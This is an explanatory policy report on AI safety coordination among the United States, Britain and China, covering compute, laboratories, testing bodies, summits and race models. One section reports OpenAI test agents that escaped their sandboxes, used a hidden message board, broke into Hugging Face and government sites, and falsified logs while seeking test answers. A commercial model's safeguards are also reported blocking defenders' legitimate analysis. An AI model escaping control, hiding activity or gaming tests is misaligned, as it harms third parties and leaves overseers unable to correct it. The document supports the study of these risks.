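# International coordination on AI safety among the United States, the United Kingdom and China, and the role of the leading research hubs

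## Where frontier AI is built and who oversees it

International coordination on AI safety means governments or laboratories adjusting their conduct to each other's to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. It ranges from exchanging warnings about accidents to setting binding limits on what anyone may build. Much of it involves the United States, China and the United Kingdom. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable systems, while the United Kingdom builds few but runs one of the best-funded public bodies that test them.

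Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one today. A model is essentially a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which a computer processes vast amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the model's output. Training requires compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models. Researchers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs and abilities of AI systems, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 24 times as much, though Epoch marks that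 figure as speculative.

Developers also decide who gets a model's weights, which are its trained parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. If a developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with enough compute can run it. The developer can then no longer monitor users or withdraw the model, and anyone who has a copy can remove its safeguards.

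A research hub is a place, such as the San Francisco Bay Area, London or Beijing, where frontier laboratories, skilled researchers, capital and computing power are concentrated. For computing power, who controls the machines usually matters more than where they are, because data centres tend to be built where land and electricity are cheap. The world's largest AI data centre is in Tennessee, and one of China's big ones is in Inner Mongolia.

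### Compute and chips

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China, according to the latest estimates in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimates are based on customs records and domestic production data. An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the shares at about 75% and 15%, with a marginal share for Britain. It covered about 500 large machines rather than the flow of chips across borders, so the difference in China's share may reflect the change in method more than a real decline.

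American companies own most AI chips. At the end of 2025, five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held more than 70% of the total, and Chinese companies held just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone had about a quarter. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the chips smuggled through 2025 were equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s, or roughly a third of all the compute in China. Including them would raise the Chinese share to perhaps 8%.

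Individual sites show the same imbalance. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, which is 7% of Epoch's estimate for Colossus 2, the Tennessee site owned by Musk's SpaceX.

National totals of AI compute overstate how much is used for frontier AI. Most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier laboratories, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from cloud companies.

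No country controls the whole supply chain for AI chips. American companies do most of the design. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon design much of the rest. A leading AI chip packages processing circuits close to stacks of fast memory so that they can exchange data quickly. The memory comes mainly from South Korea. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which project patterns onto silicon with light of very short wavelength, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. TSMC began operating an expansion in the United States in 2025, but the world still depends on its plants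 in Taiwan.

China is weakest in the middle of this chain, where chips are made. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which is not a neutral source, says China has some of the best AI engineers in the world but attributes its lag to poor chip-making equipment. Epoch AI's analysts reach a similar conclusion from production data. Huawei has to use older manufacturing processes. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia that year. American export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and the tools to make them, account for a good part of this gap.

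### Laboratories and cities

AI models are spread more evenly across countries than chips are. Of the notable AI models released in 2025, Stanford HAI attributes 50 to the United States, 30 to China, five to South Korea, and one each to Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. Epoch's staff decide which models are notable based on technical advances, historical importance or heavy citation, and a small specialised model counts as much as a giant one. The tally is therefore a rough guide to each country's activity but a poor measure of its power. It also changes as Epoch adds older models to its list. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's number had doubled from 15 the year before, whereas Stanford's own report shows releases falling in every major region, most likely because the news report compared two editions of the list.

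Companies rather than universities build most frontier AI, and industry produced 87 of the 95 models in the 2025 list. The table lists the main laboratories and their home cities.

| Hub | Leading laboratories | Notable models in 2025, as counted by Stanford HAI |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta | OpenAI 19, Google 12, Anthropic 7, xAI 5, Meta 3 |
| London | Google DeepMind | Included in Google's 12 |
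| Beijing | ByteDance, Moonshot, Z.ai, Baidu, Tsinghua University | Tsinghua 4; ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai 3 each; Baidu 1 |
| Hangzhou | Alibaba, DeepSeek | Alibaba 11, DeepSeek 4 |
| Shenzhen | Huawei, Tencent | Neither among the 20 organisations listed |

Two Hangzhou companies thus account for about half of China's total. On the American side the clustering shows up most plainly in money. California took $218 billion of the $285.9 billion in private AI investment that the United States attracted in 2025, by the Stanford figures that The Next Web reported, against $12.4 billion for the whole of China. (Private investment misses what Chinese state funds put in, so the true ratio is smaller than 23 to one. Nobody outside China knows by how much.)

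London appears in the table because Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, and its researchers help build Gemini, one of the few model families at the frontier. But Google, which is based in California, has owned the company since 2014, and people who compile AI statistics have never agreed on which country to credit. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, published by Epoch AI, includes a data table that lists the United Kingdom as a country of origin for Gemini 3 Pro, while another Epoch table lists the United States. In October 2026, a report in The Indian Express described Britain as "not home to any major AI developers", which is true by ownership but not by where the researchers work.

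For coordination, who owns an AI developer probably matters more than where it is located. Britain can make laws for an office in London, but Google, an American company that answers to the American government, decides whether to release a Gemini model or show it to British officials first. When reporters asked whether the British government could count on seeing new models, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

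### The public testing bodies

Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, often before their release. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". Test results it published before that order carry the name CAISI. NIST presents the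 centre as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial systems. China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing universities and institutes rather than a government laboratory.

The United States has more frontier AI to test than the United Kingdom but spends less on testing it. The Associated Press (2026) puts the American centre's budget at about $10 million a year, one-eighth of AISI's. The centre's place in the government is also unsettled. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

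### The distance between American and Chinese models

Despite the large gap in compute, every serious measurement finds that Chinese models typically trail the frontier by less than a year. Part of the reason is that Chinese developers train capable models with relatively little compute. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of its estimate for GPT-4 three years earlier.

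The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results on many standard tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI has a separate, more often quoted figure for open-weight models, which it says have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months in 2026. This compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, but the two comparisons overlap heavily because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. To account for statistical uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated them many times from resampled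 test results and treated an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This is a generous standard, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch instead required the open model's score to be actually higher.

Epoch also thinks its method may understate the gap, for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. American laboratories also sometimes hold back their most capable models, so the comparison excludes them.

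AISI measured something narrower, the ability to carry out cyberattacks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and found that they matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of mostly six to ten months in 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to break into on its own, from start to finish. On one of these, which involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the network results as weaker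 evidence, since it has fewer of them, and the simulated networks have no active defenders.

It also gives two warnings. The tests cover only cyber skills, so they don't show how far behind Chinese models are at anything else. They also don't show that open-weight developers will match the unusually large jump that two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The second warning looks justified. By October 2026 the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and when AISI and CAISI jointly examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, they found it well below the newest frontier models.

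CAISI ran DeepSeek's V4-Pro through nine tests in five fields, from mathematics to software engineering, and judged it about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI included two sets of questions that the developers could not have seen in advance. Epoch suspects that open-weight models do worse on private tests, which may partly explain why CAISI's estimate is longer than Epoch's four months. CAISI is also an agency of one of the competing countries, which is a reason to want the result repeated elsewhere.

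At the other extreme, Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the top American model only 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one in March 2026. This figure measures a difference in scores rather than time, and a small difference in scores can take months to close. Taken together, the evidence suggests that Chinese laboratories reach a given level of ability roughly four to eight months after American ones, and that estimates based only on public tests probably understate the gap.

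### Rules at home

The US federal government relies on commitments from AI companies that are voluntary. In September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior officers of several companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their frontier models during training and use, guard against cyber, biological and chemical threats, hire outside assessors, and set up independent board committees to receive the audit reports and make sure the company fixes any failings. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "morally binding". Firmer federal measures may follow, as Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI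 to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force has 120 days to recommend a federal response. Stanford HAI describes a federal shift towards deregulation alongside a record number of AI bills in state legislatures. California's law matters most because leading AI developers have offices there. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

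Britain has no statute on frontier AI. Existing regulators apply existing law in fields such as medicine and finance. AISI sees new models only because developers have agreed to show them, and it cannot compel a company to hand over a model or delay a release. The government's warnings have nonetheless become more urgent. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee in November 2026 that AISI believes, but is not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, the Associated Press reported.

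China has the most binding rules of the three, though they grew out of concerns other than AI safety. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of swaying public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Developers must also protect users' data and keep the service from producing illegal material. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, leads enforcement, and much of what it checks is political content. The measures apply only to services offered to the public, so they don't cover a laboratory that trains a model and uses it only in-house, however capable the model is.

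## Why one country's safety choices affect the others

In the summer of 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the computers of another company and a foreign government. OpenAI was using the models only in-house, and China's rules on public AI services don't cover in-house use.

The argument for international coordination has three premises. First, serious AI failures cross borders, so careless developers can harm countries that do not regulate them. Second, a developer that fears losing a race spends less on safety, so a country that is careful alone puts itself at a disadvantage and may not stay careful. Third, when only a few actors can build the most capable systems, an agreement must include all of them to achieve much, but it is easier to reach than an agreement among many. If these premises hold, governments have a reason to bargain over safety even with rivals they distrust. The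 evidence is considerably stronger for the first premise than for the second.

### Failures that cross borders

Hugging Face is an American company whose website hosts AI models and data sets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how an autonomous AI system broke into part of the company's network, copied some internal data and stole passwords and access keys. At the time of publication, the company did not know whose model was responsible.

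OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to the company's own training runs and tests of hacking skill. OpenAI was running agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). In May some agents began using Artifactory, a tool that OpenAI hosted for installing software, as a message board where they left files for one another. Within two weeks an agent had also used the tool to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the tool in early July did not know about the message board or see what it meant. They had the tool rebuilt and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

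ExploitGym, the test behind the attack, requires an agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Stuck agents looked for answers elsewhere. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face access keys that users had left exposed on the internet, and the next day agents used previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by the American broadcaster VOA. OpenAI's monitoring raised no alarm until 19 July, and the company made the connection to Hugging Face a day later. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores, because most of them already had the hidden code and OpenAI's scoring did not check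 how they had got it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. The case shows that an AI system can escape its developer's control, but because both companies are American, it gives little evidence of how one country's safety failures affect others.

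The Australian case did cross a border. On 18 June an agent from the US company OpenAI, working on a question about medical spending, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, while reviewing old test and training runs, but did not report it until 10 September, when it wrote to an email address meant for security tips from the public. Australian staff read the message the next day, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September, three months after it happened.

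OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, and Australian officials classed the incident as low impact. They were more worried about the delay. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised for it at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said the company would support mandatory breach reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email. OpenAI's agents had entered at least five Australian government websites, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

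In a similar case in Germany, a group of OpenAI agents took over a wiki site. Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. The company then filed an incident report with European Union regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026).

A failure in an American laboratory can reach computers in other countries, whose governments may have no independent way of finding out. Britain is exposed in the same way, although AISI examines some models before release. The known damage in 2026 consisted of some leaked data, stolen keys and a lot of repair work. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and expects many other models to reach comparable abilities soon. But a disaster that harms whole countries is still an extrapolation from a data breach, and people disagree widely about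 how likely it is.

### What a race does to caution

Safety work takes time and compute that a developer could otherwise use to make its next model more capable. After the July attack, OpenAI delayed its frontier training runs. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the share of the company's compute going to alignment, or getting models to act as people intend, had "substantially increased" to a low double-digit percentage. Reviewing past runs for other incidents costs OpenAI more than $500,000 a day and uses about 7,000 processors.

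OpenAI evidently could have spent more. That fits the second premise, but it does not prove that competition had kept the spending down, since OpenAI may not have seen the danger. The delay to its training runs counts slightly against the premise, because it shows that a company in a close race can slow down once a danger is plain. But the heads of some leading laboratories have called for the industry to slow down together, which suggests that they find it hard to slow down alone. For now, the premise rests more on reasoning about incentives than on observation.

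A small example shows how the incentives work. Suppose two countries compete for a prize worth 100, such as the economic and military benefits of advanced AI. Each can be careful or go fast. If they move at the same speed, they split the prize equally. If only one goes fast, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If either goes fast, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe in which each country loses 200, so each country's expected payoff is its share of the prize minus 200 × *p*. For example, a country that goes fast alone at a risk of 10% can expect 80 − 20 = 60.

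| Risk if anyone goes fast | Both careful | One fast, one careful | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 / 50 | 60 / 0 | 30 / 30 |
| 20% | 50 / 50 | 40 / −20 | 10 / 10 |

At 10%, each country does better by going fast whatever the other does. Going fast yields 60 rather than 50 if the other is careful, and 30 rather than nothing if the other goes fast. Both therefore go fast and get 30 each, when both could have had 50 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful does little, because each side gains by breaking it even if it fully trusts the other. An agreement needs enforcement, and the expected penalty for cheating has to exceed the 10 that a country would gain by it. If inspectors catch only half of all cheats, the penalty has to be more than 20.

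At 20%, going fast against a careful rival yields only 40, so a country that expects the other to be careful has no reason to cheat. It still has a reason to go fast if it expects the other to do so, since 10 is better than −20. This is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but who will each chase a hare if they doubt the others. Both careful and both fast are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on how confident each country is that the other will be careful. With these numbers, being careful is the better choice for a country that is at least 75% sure of the other. Countries can build that confidence without any penalties, for instance by giving advance notice of large training runs or hosting each other's scientists.

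The incentives change at a risk of 15%, where the extra 30 from going fast alone equals the expected loss. A treaty between governments that believe the risk is lower needs inspectors and sanctions, but if they all believe it is higher, they may manage with much less. One sceptical government is enough to spoil the agreement, because a country that puts the risk at 10% will go fast whatever its rival does, and a rival that puts it at 20% will expect this and go fast as well.

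Talks about risk therefore have a practical use even when they set no limits. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told VOA that the most realistic goal for Washington and Beijing was to begin discussing how each sees the risks.

The example has serious limits. Its numbers are invented, and the 15% threshold depends on them. If the loss from a catastrophe were 2,000 instead of 200, the threshold would be 1.5%, so two governments could agree on the probability of a catastrophe but disagree about which game they are in because one thinks the disaster would be worse. The example also assumes the risk is the same whether one country races or both do. If a second racer doubled the risk, then above 15% each country would do best to be careful whatever the other did, and neither would need a treaty.

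The example also covers a single decision, whereas real countries can respond to each other over years. At a risk of 10%, a country that cheats gains 10 once but loses 20 in every later round if the other side goes fast from then on. The prospect of those losses can sustain an agreement without outside enforcement, unless the first round decides the race. The example also has each country make one choice, while in reality several companies in each country set their own pace.

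### How many racers, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University, models a race between any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with a probability equal to its level of safety, and otherwise ends in disaster. The model also includes enmity, a measure of how much each team minds another team's success, which ranges from 0 (the team does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

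Armstrong and his co-authors then worked out the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level, for three situations that differ in what the teams know. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and capability ranges from 0 to 2, a range wide enough for differences in skill to outweigh anything a team gains by dropping its precautions.

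| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger in nearly every case, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Lower enmity always reduces the danger. Halving it lowers the danger for two fully informed teams from 42% to 23%.

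Surprisingly, teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own, because no team then knows that it is behind or that a rival is close. They are usually least safe when they know everyone's capability, although when enmity is low and skill counts for little, this can be safer than each team knowing only its own. Real laboratories are close to the bottom row of the table, since each can judge from public test scores roughly where the others stand.

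This result applies only to information about capability. The teams in the model already know exactly how dangerous it is to cut corners. Real governments don't, and in the two-country example their beliefs about that danger matter a great deal. The safest exchange between countries would therefore cover accidents and safety methods and reveal little about how capable each side's models are. In practice the two are hard to separate. OpenAI's report on the July attack is a safety warning, but it also shows competitors what an unreleased model could do. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

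The results for two and five teams are also relevant to the third premise, that agreement is necessary, and easier to reach, when few actors matter. The United States and China together receive more than four-fifths of the world's new AI compute, and neither can remove the danger alone while the other keeps racing. But two governments have only one relationship to manage, whereas ten would have 45. Each government can also see that the outcome depends on its own conduct, so it is less tempted to leave the effort to others.

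Counting governments understates the number of competitors, because the competitors are laboratories, and perhaps a dozen of them matter. A deal between the United States and China would reduce the number of independent competitors only if each government could hold its own companies to it. The American government currently relies on voluntary commitments, so it does not yet meet this condition.

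### A lead or a threat as a substitute for agreement

A country that is far enough ahead might not need an agreement, because it could be careful and still win. The race model partly supports this. When every team knows how far along the others are, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a safety level of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives complete safety. Beyond a certain gap, catching up would require the second team to take so much risk that trying is not worth it.

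The lead in that formula is the gap between the two best teams, whatever country they are in. OpenAI's closest competitors are other American companies, so it can't use the four to eight months by which American models lead Chinese ones for safety work without losing ground to Anthropic or Google. A national lead gives companies time for safety only if those inside the country slow down together, which itself requires coordination, though this is easier than coordination between countries.

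The country behind also has to accept that it can't catch up. VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is still close enough to believe it can. A lead also doesn't ensure that the country ahead will use it well. American laboratories were ahead throughout the summer of 2026, when OpenAI failed to act on its own early warnings. A larger lead would probably make it easier to be cautious, which is a good reason for the United States to want one, but ensuring caution would still require an agreement.

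Threats are another possible substitute. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that AI projects are easy to sabotage, for example through cyberattacks. If one state tried to gain a dominant position through AI, its rivals could disable the project before it succeeded. Each state would know this and hold back. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither nuclear power could attack without being destroyed in return. The three say that they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks, and that MAIM can prevent escalation if states maintain it carefully.

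In the two-country example, sabotage acts as a penalty on racing. At a risk of 10%, it only has to lower the payoff of racing alone by more than 10 to make caution the better choice against a careful rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues for cooperation over a race, treats this kind of deterrence as promising because it would slow both sides down, but raises three problems. Threats of sabotage could lead to military escalation. If states protected their AI projects well enough against cyberattack and other covert means, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and that would be dangerously unstable. Sabotage would also probably delay progress rather than stop it for good.

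Deterrence also does little about accidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test inside a company, and no foreign government would have treated that test as a bid for dominance. Worse, such an accident could look like sabotage. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it could not tell which model was behind it, and Australia did not notice its intruder. If the same agents had got into a Chinese research network while both countries were threatening each other's AI projects, Beijing would have had to guess whether it was seeing a runaway test or an American attack. States that rely on deterrence therefore need a way to warn each other, such as the incident channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up. They also need a shared understanding of which projects are forbidden and a way to detect them. An agreement would have to settle the same things, so deterrence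 makes more sense as a way to enforce an agreement than as a replacement for one.

### Open-weight models

An agreement among a few countries depends on no other country being able to build dangerous systems. Open-weight models weaken that condition because the best of them trail the frontier by only months. OpenAI expects open-source models to match the abilities behind the July attack soon. A limit that the United States and China agreed on today might cover only part of the world's dangerous systems within a year.

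Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to understand what the intruders had done. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's security team first tried a model from a leading American company, but its safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen access keys from leaving its network. A ban on publishing such models would have denied the team this tool. Hugging Face says that defenders should have their own model ready before an attack, but that its experience is no argument against safeguards on commercial models.

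Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, so an agreement that included China could cover the decision to publish a model as well as the decision to train it. The two governments could, for instance, require dangerous-capability tests before publication and allow harmless models to be released. That would work for new frontier models, which still take more compute than most countries or companies have. It would not affect weights that are already public, and it would become less effective at controlling older capabilities, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5.

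The objection is therefore strong against a permanent agreement based on a fixed level of capability, but weaker against one that covers only the newest models. New dangers appear in those models first, and even a delay of several months gives others time to repair the flaws that a new model can exploit. Negotiators would have to revise such an agreement often and add other countries as their laboratories caught up.

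## The summits from Bletchley Park to the proposed Manchester Compact

In November 2023 the United States, Britain and China endorsed a joint text on the dangers of frontier AI for the first time, at the AI Safety Summit held at Bletchley Park under Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister. Governments met again in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and safety took up a smaller share of the agenda each time. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, wants to make safety the main focus again through a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 will agree in November 2027.

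### Bletchley Park

Sunak invited China because he thought a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to involve every leading AI power. Liz Truss, his predecessor, publicly asked him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a tool of state control and that Britain should work out its approach with other democracies. More than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals objected instead that Sunak had given too many seats to big technology companies and spent too much of the time on distant dangers, at the expense of people whom AI was already harming.

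In the end Sunak split the meeting. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, came for the first day, when China and other governments issued the Bletchley Declaration, which described the risks of AI. On the second day Sunak met a smaller group of allied governments and AI companies, without China. This group backed the first practical measure, a plan for governments to help test new models before release.

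Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration (mitk.am, 2026), as did the European Union. They agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or because a system does something nobody intended. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They placed a strong responsibility for safety on developers. They also undertook to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write their own policies in light of it, accepting that those policies would differ from country to country.

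A government could endorse the declaration without changing anything at home. It sets no limit on what anyone may build and does not define when a model is too dangerous to release. It does not require anyone to report accidents, provides for no inspectors, and leaves out military AI.

The Bletchley Declaration was still worth having. In the previous section's two-country example, governments can do without enforcement only if both consider the risk of racing high enough. American and Chinese support for the word "catastrophic" is weak evidence that they do, since neither had to act on it, but no such joint statement existed before Bletchley.

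### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the next summit in May 2024. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries, including the United States and Britain, adopted the Seoul Declaration together with the EU. The declaration treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as equal goals. China did not attend the leaders' session. Its representatives attended the ministers' meeting the next day but did not sign the resulting statement, although 27 other countries and the EU did.

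The ministers' statement is the most specific safety text of the series. Its signatories agreed to work on thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions. Their examples included a model that could help a terrorist group obtain chemical or biological weapons and one that could evade human oversight. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. Sixteen companies also made related promises in Seoul.

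The French government called that summit, held in February 2025, the AI Action Summit and gave much of the programme to investment, jobs and AI in the public interest. The closing statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, lists six priorities, ranging from narrowing digital divides to avoiding concentrated markets. One priority includes "safe" among seven adjectives for the kind of AI the signatories want. The signatories praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul but left the thresholds out of the statement.

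About 60 countries signed, including China. The United States and Britain refused, apparently for opposite reasons. A British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. mitk.am cites the episode as an example of Britain's habit of following the United States out of international agreements. Britain's stated reason is plausible, since the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days. But refusing also let ministers avoid a quarrel with a new American administration, and nobody outside the government can say which reason mattered more.

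India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, which focused mainly on access to AI for poorer countries. More than 80 countries endorsed the closing declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China, although American officials used the summit to reject any global governance of AI. The declaration is voluntary. Secure and trusted AI is one of its seven themes, which also include skills, science and economic growth.

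Meetings outside the series moved in a similar direction. At the 2026 summit of the G7, a group of rich democracies, in France, the AI commitments centred on protecting children, although leaders also discussed supply chains and sharing information about incidents, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In September 2026 the Trump administration hosted G20 ministers in North Carolina and won their support for guidelines called the Carolina Principles. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that every member endorsed them, including China and Russia. Under the principles, governments should regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it, and consider what is lost by delaying a useful product. The meeting also produced an AI Prosperity Compact, and the opening lines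 published by the G20 Research Group are about productivity, competitiveness and factory floors.

| Text | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley plan for testing before release, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul statement (ministers), May 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
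| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carolina Principles (G20), September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The only texts that all three governments have endorsed required almost nothing of them. China did not join the testing plan or the ministers' work on thresholds, the two efforts that came closest to practical safety measures. That doesn't prove China would refuse such measures today, because Sunak did not include it in the testing plan and China never explained in detail why it held back in Seoul. But the list of signatures provides no evidence that summits have been leading the three towards firmer commitments, and the most recent text they all endorsed advises against building new institutions.

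### The International AI Safety Report

Bletchley's most lasting product is a review of the scientific evidence. The 30 countries at the summit commissioned it, according to the House of Lords Library. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI research, chairs it. Around a hundred independent specialists contribute, and AISI staff run the project.

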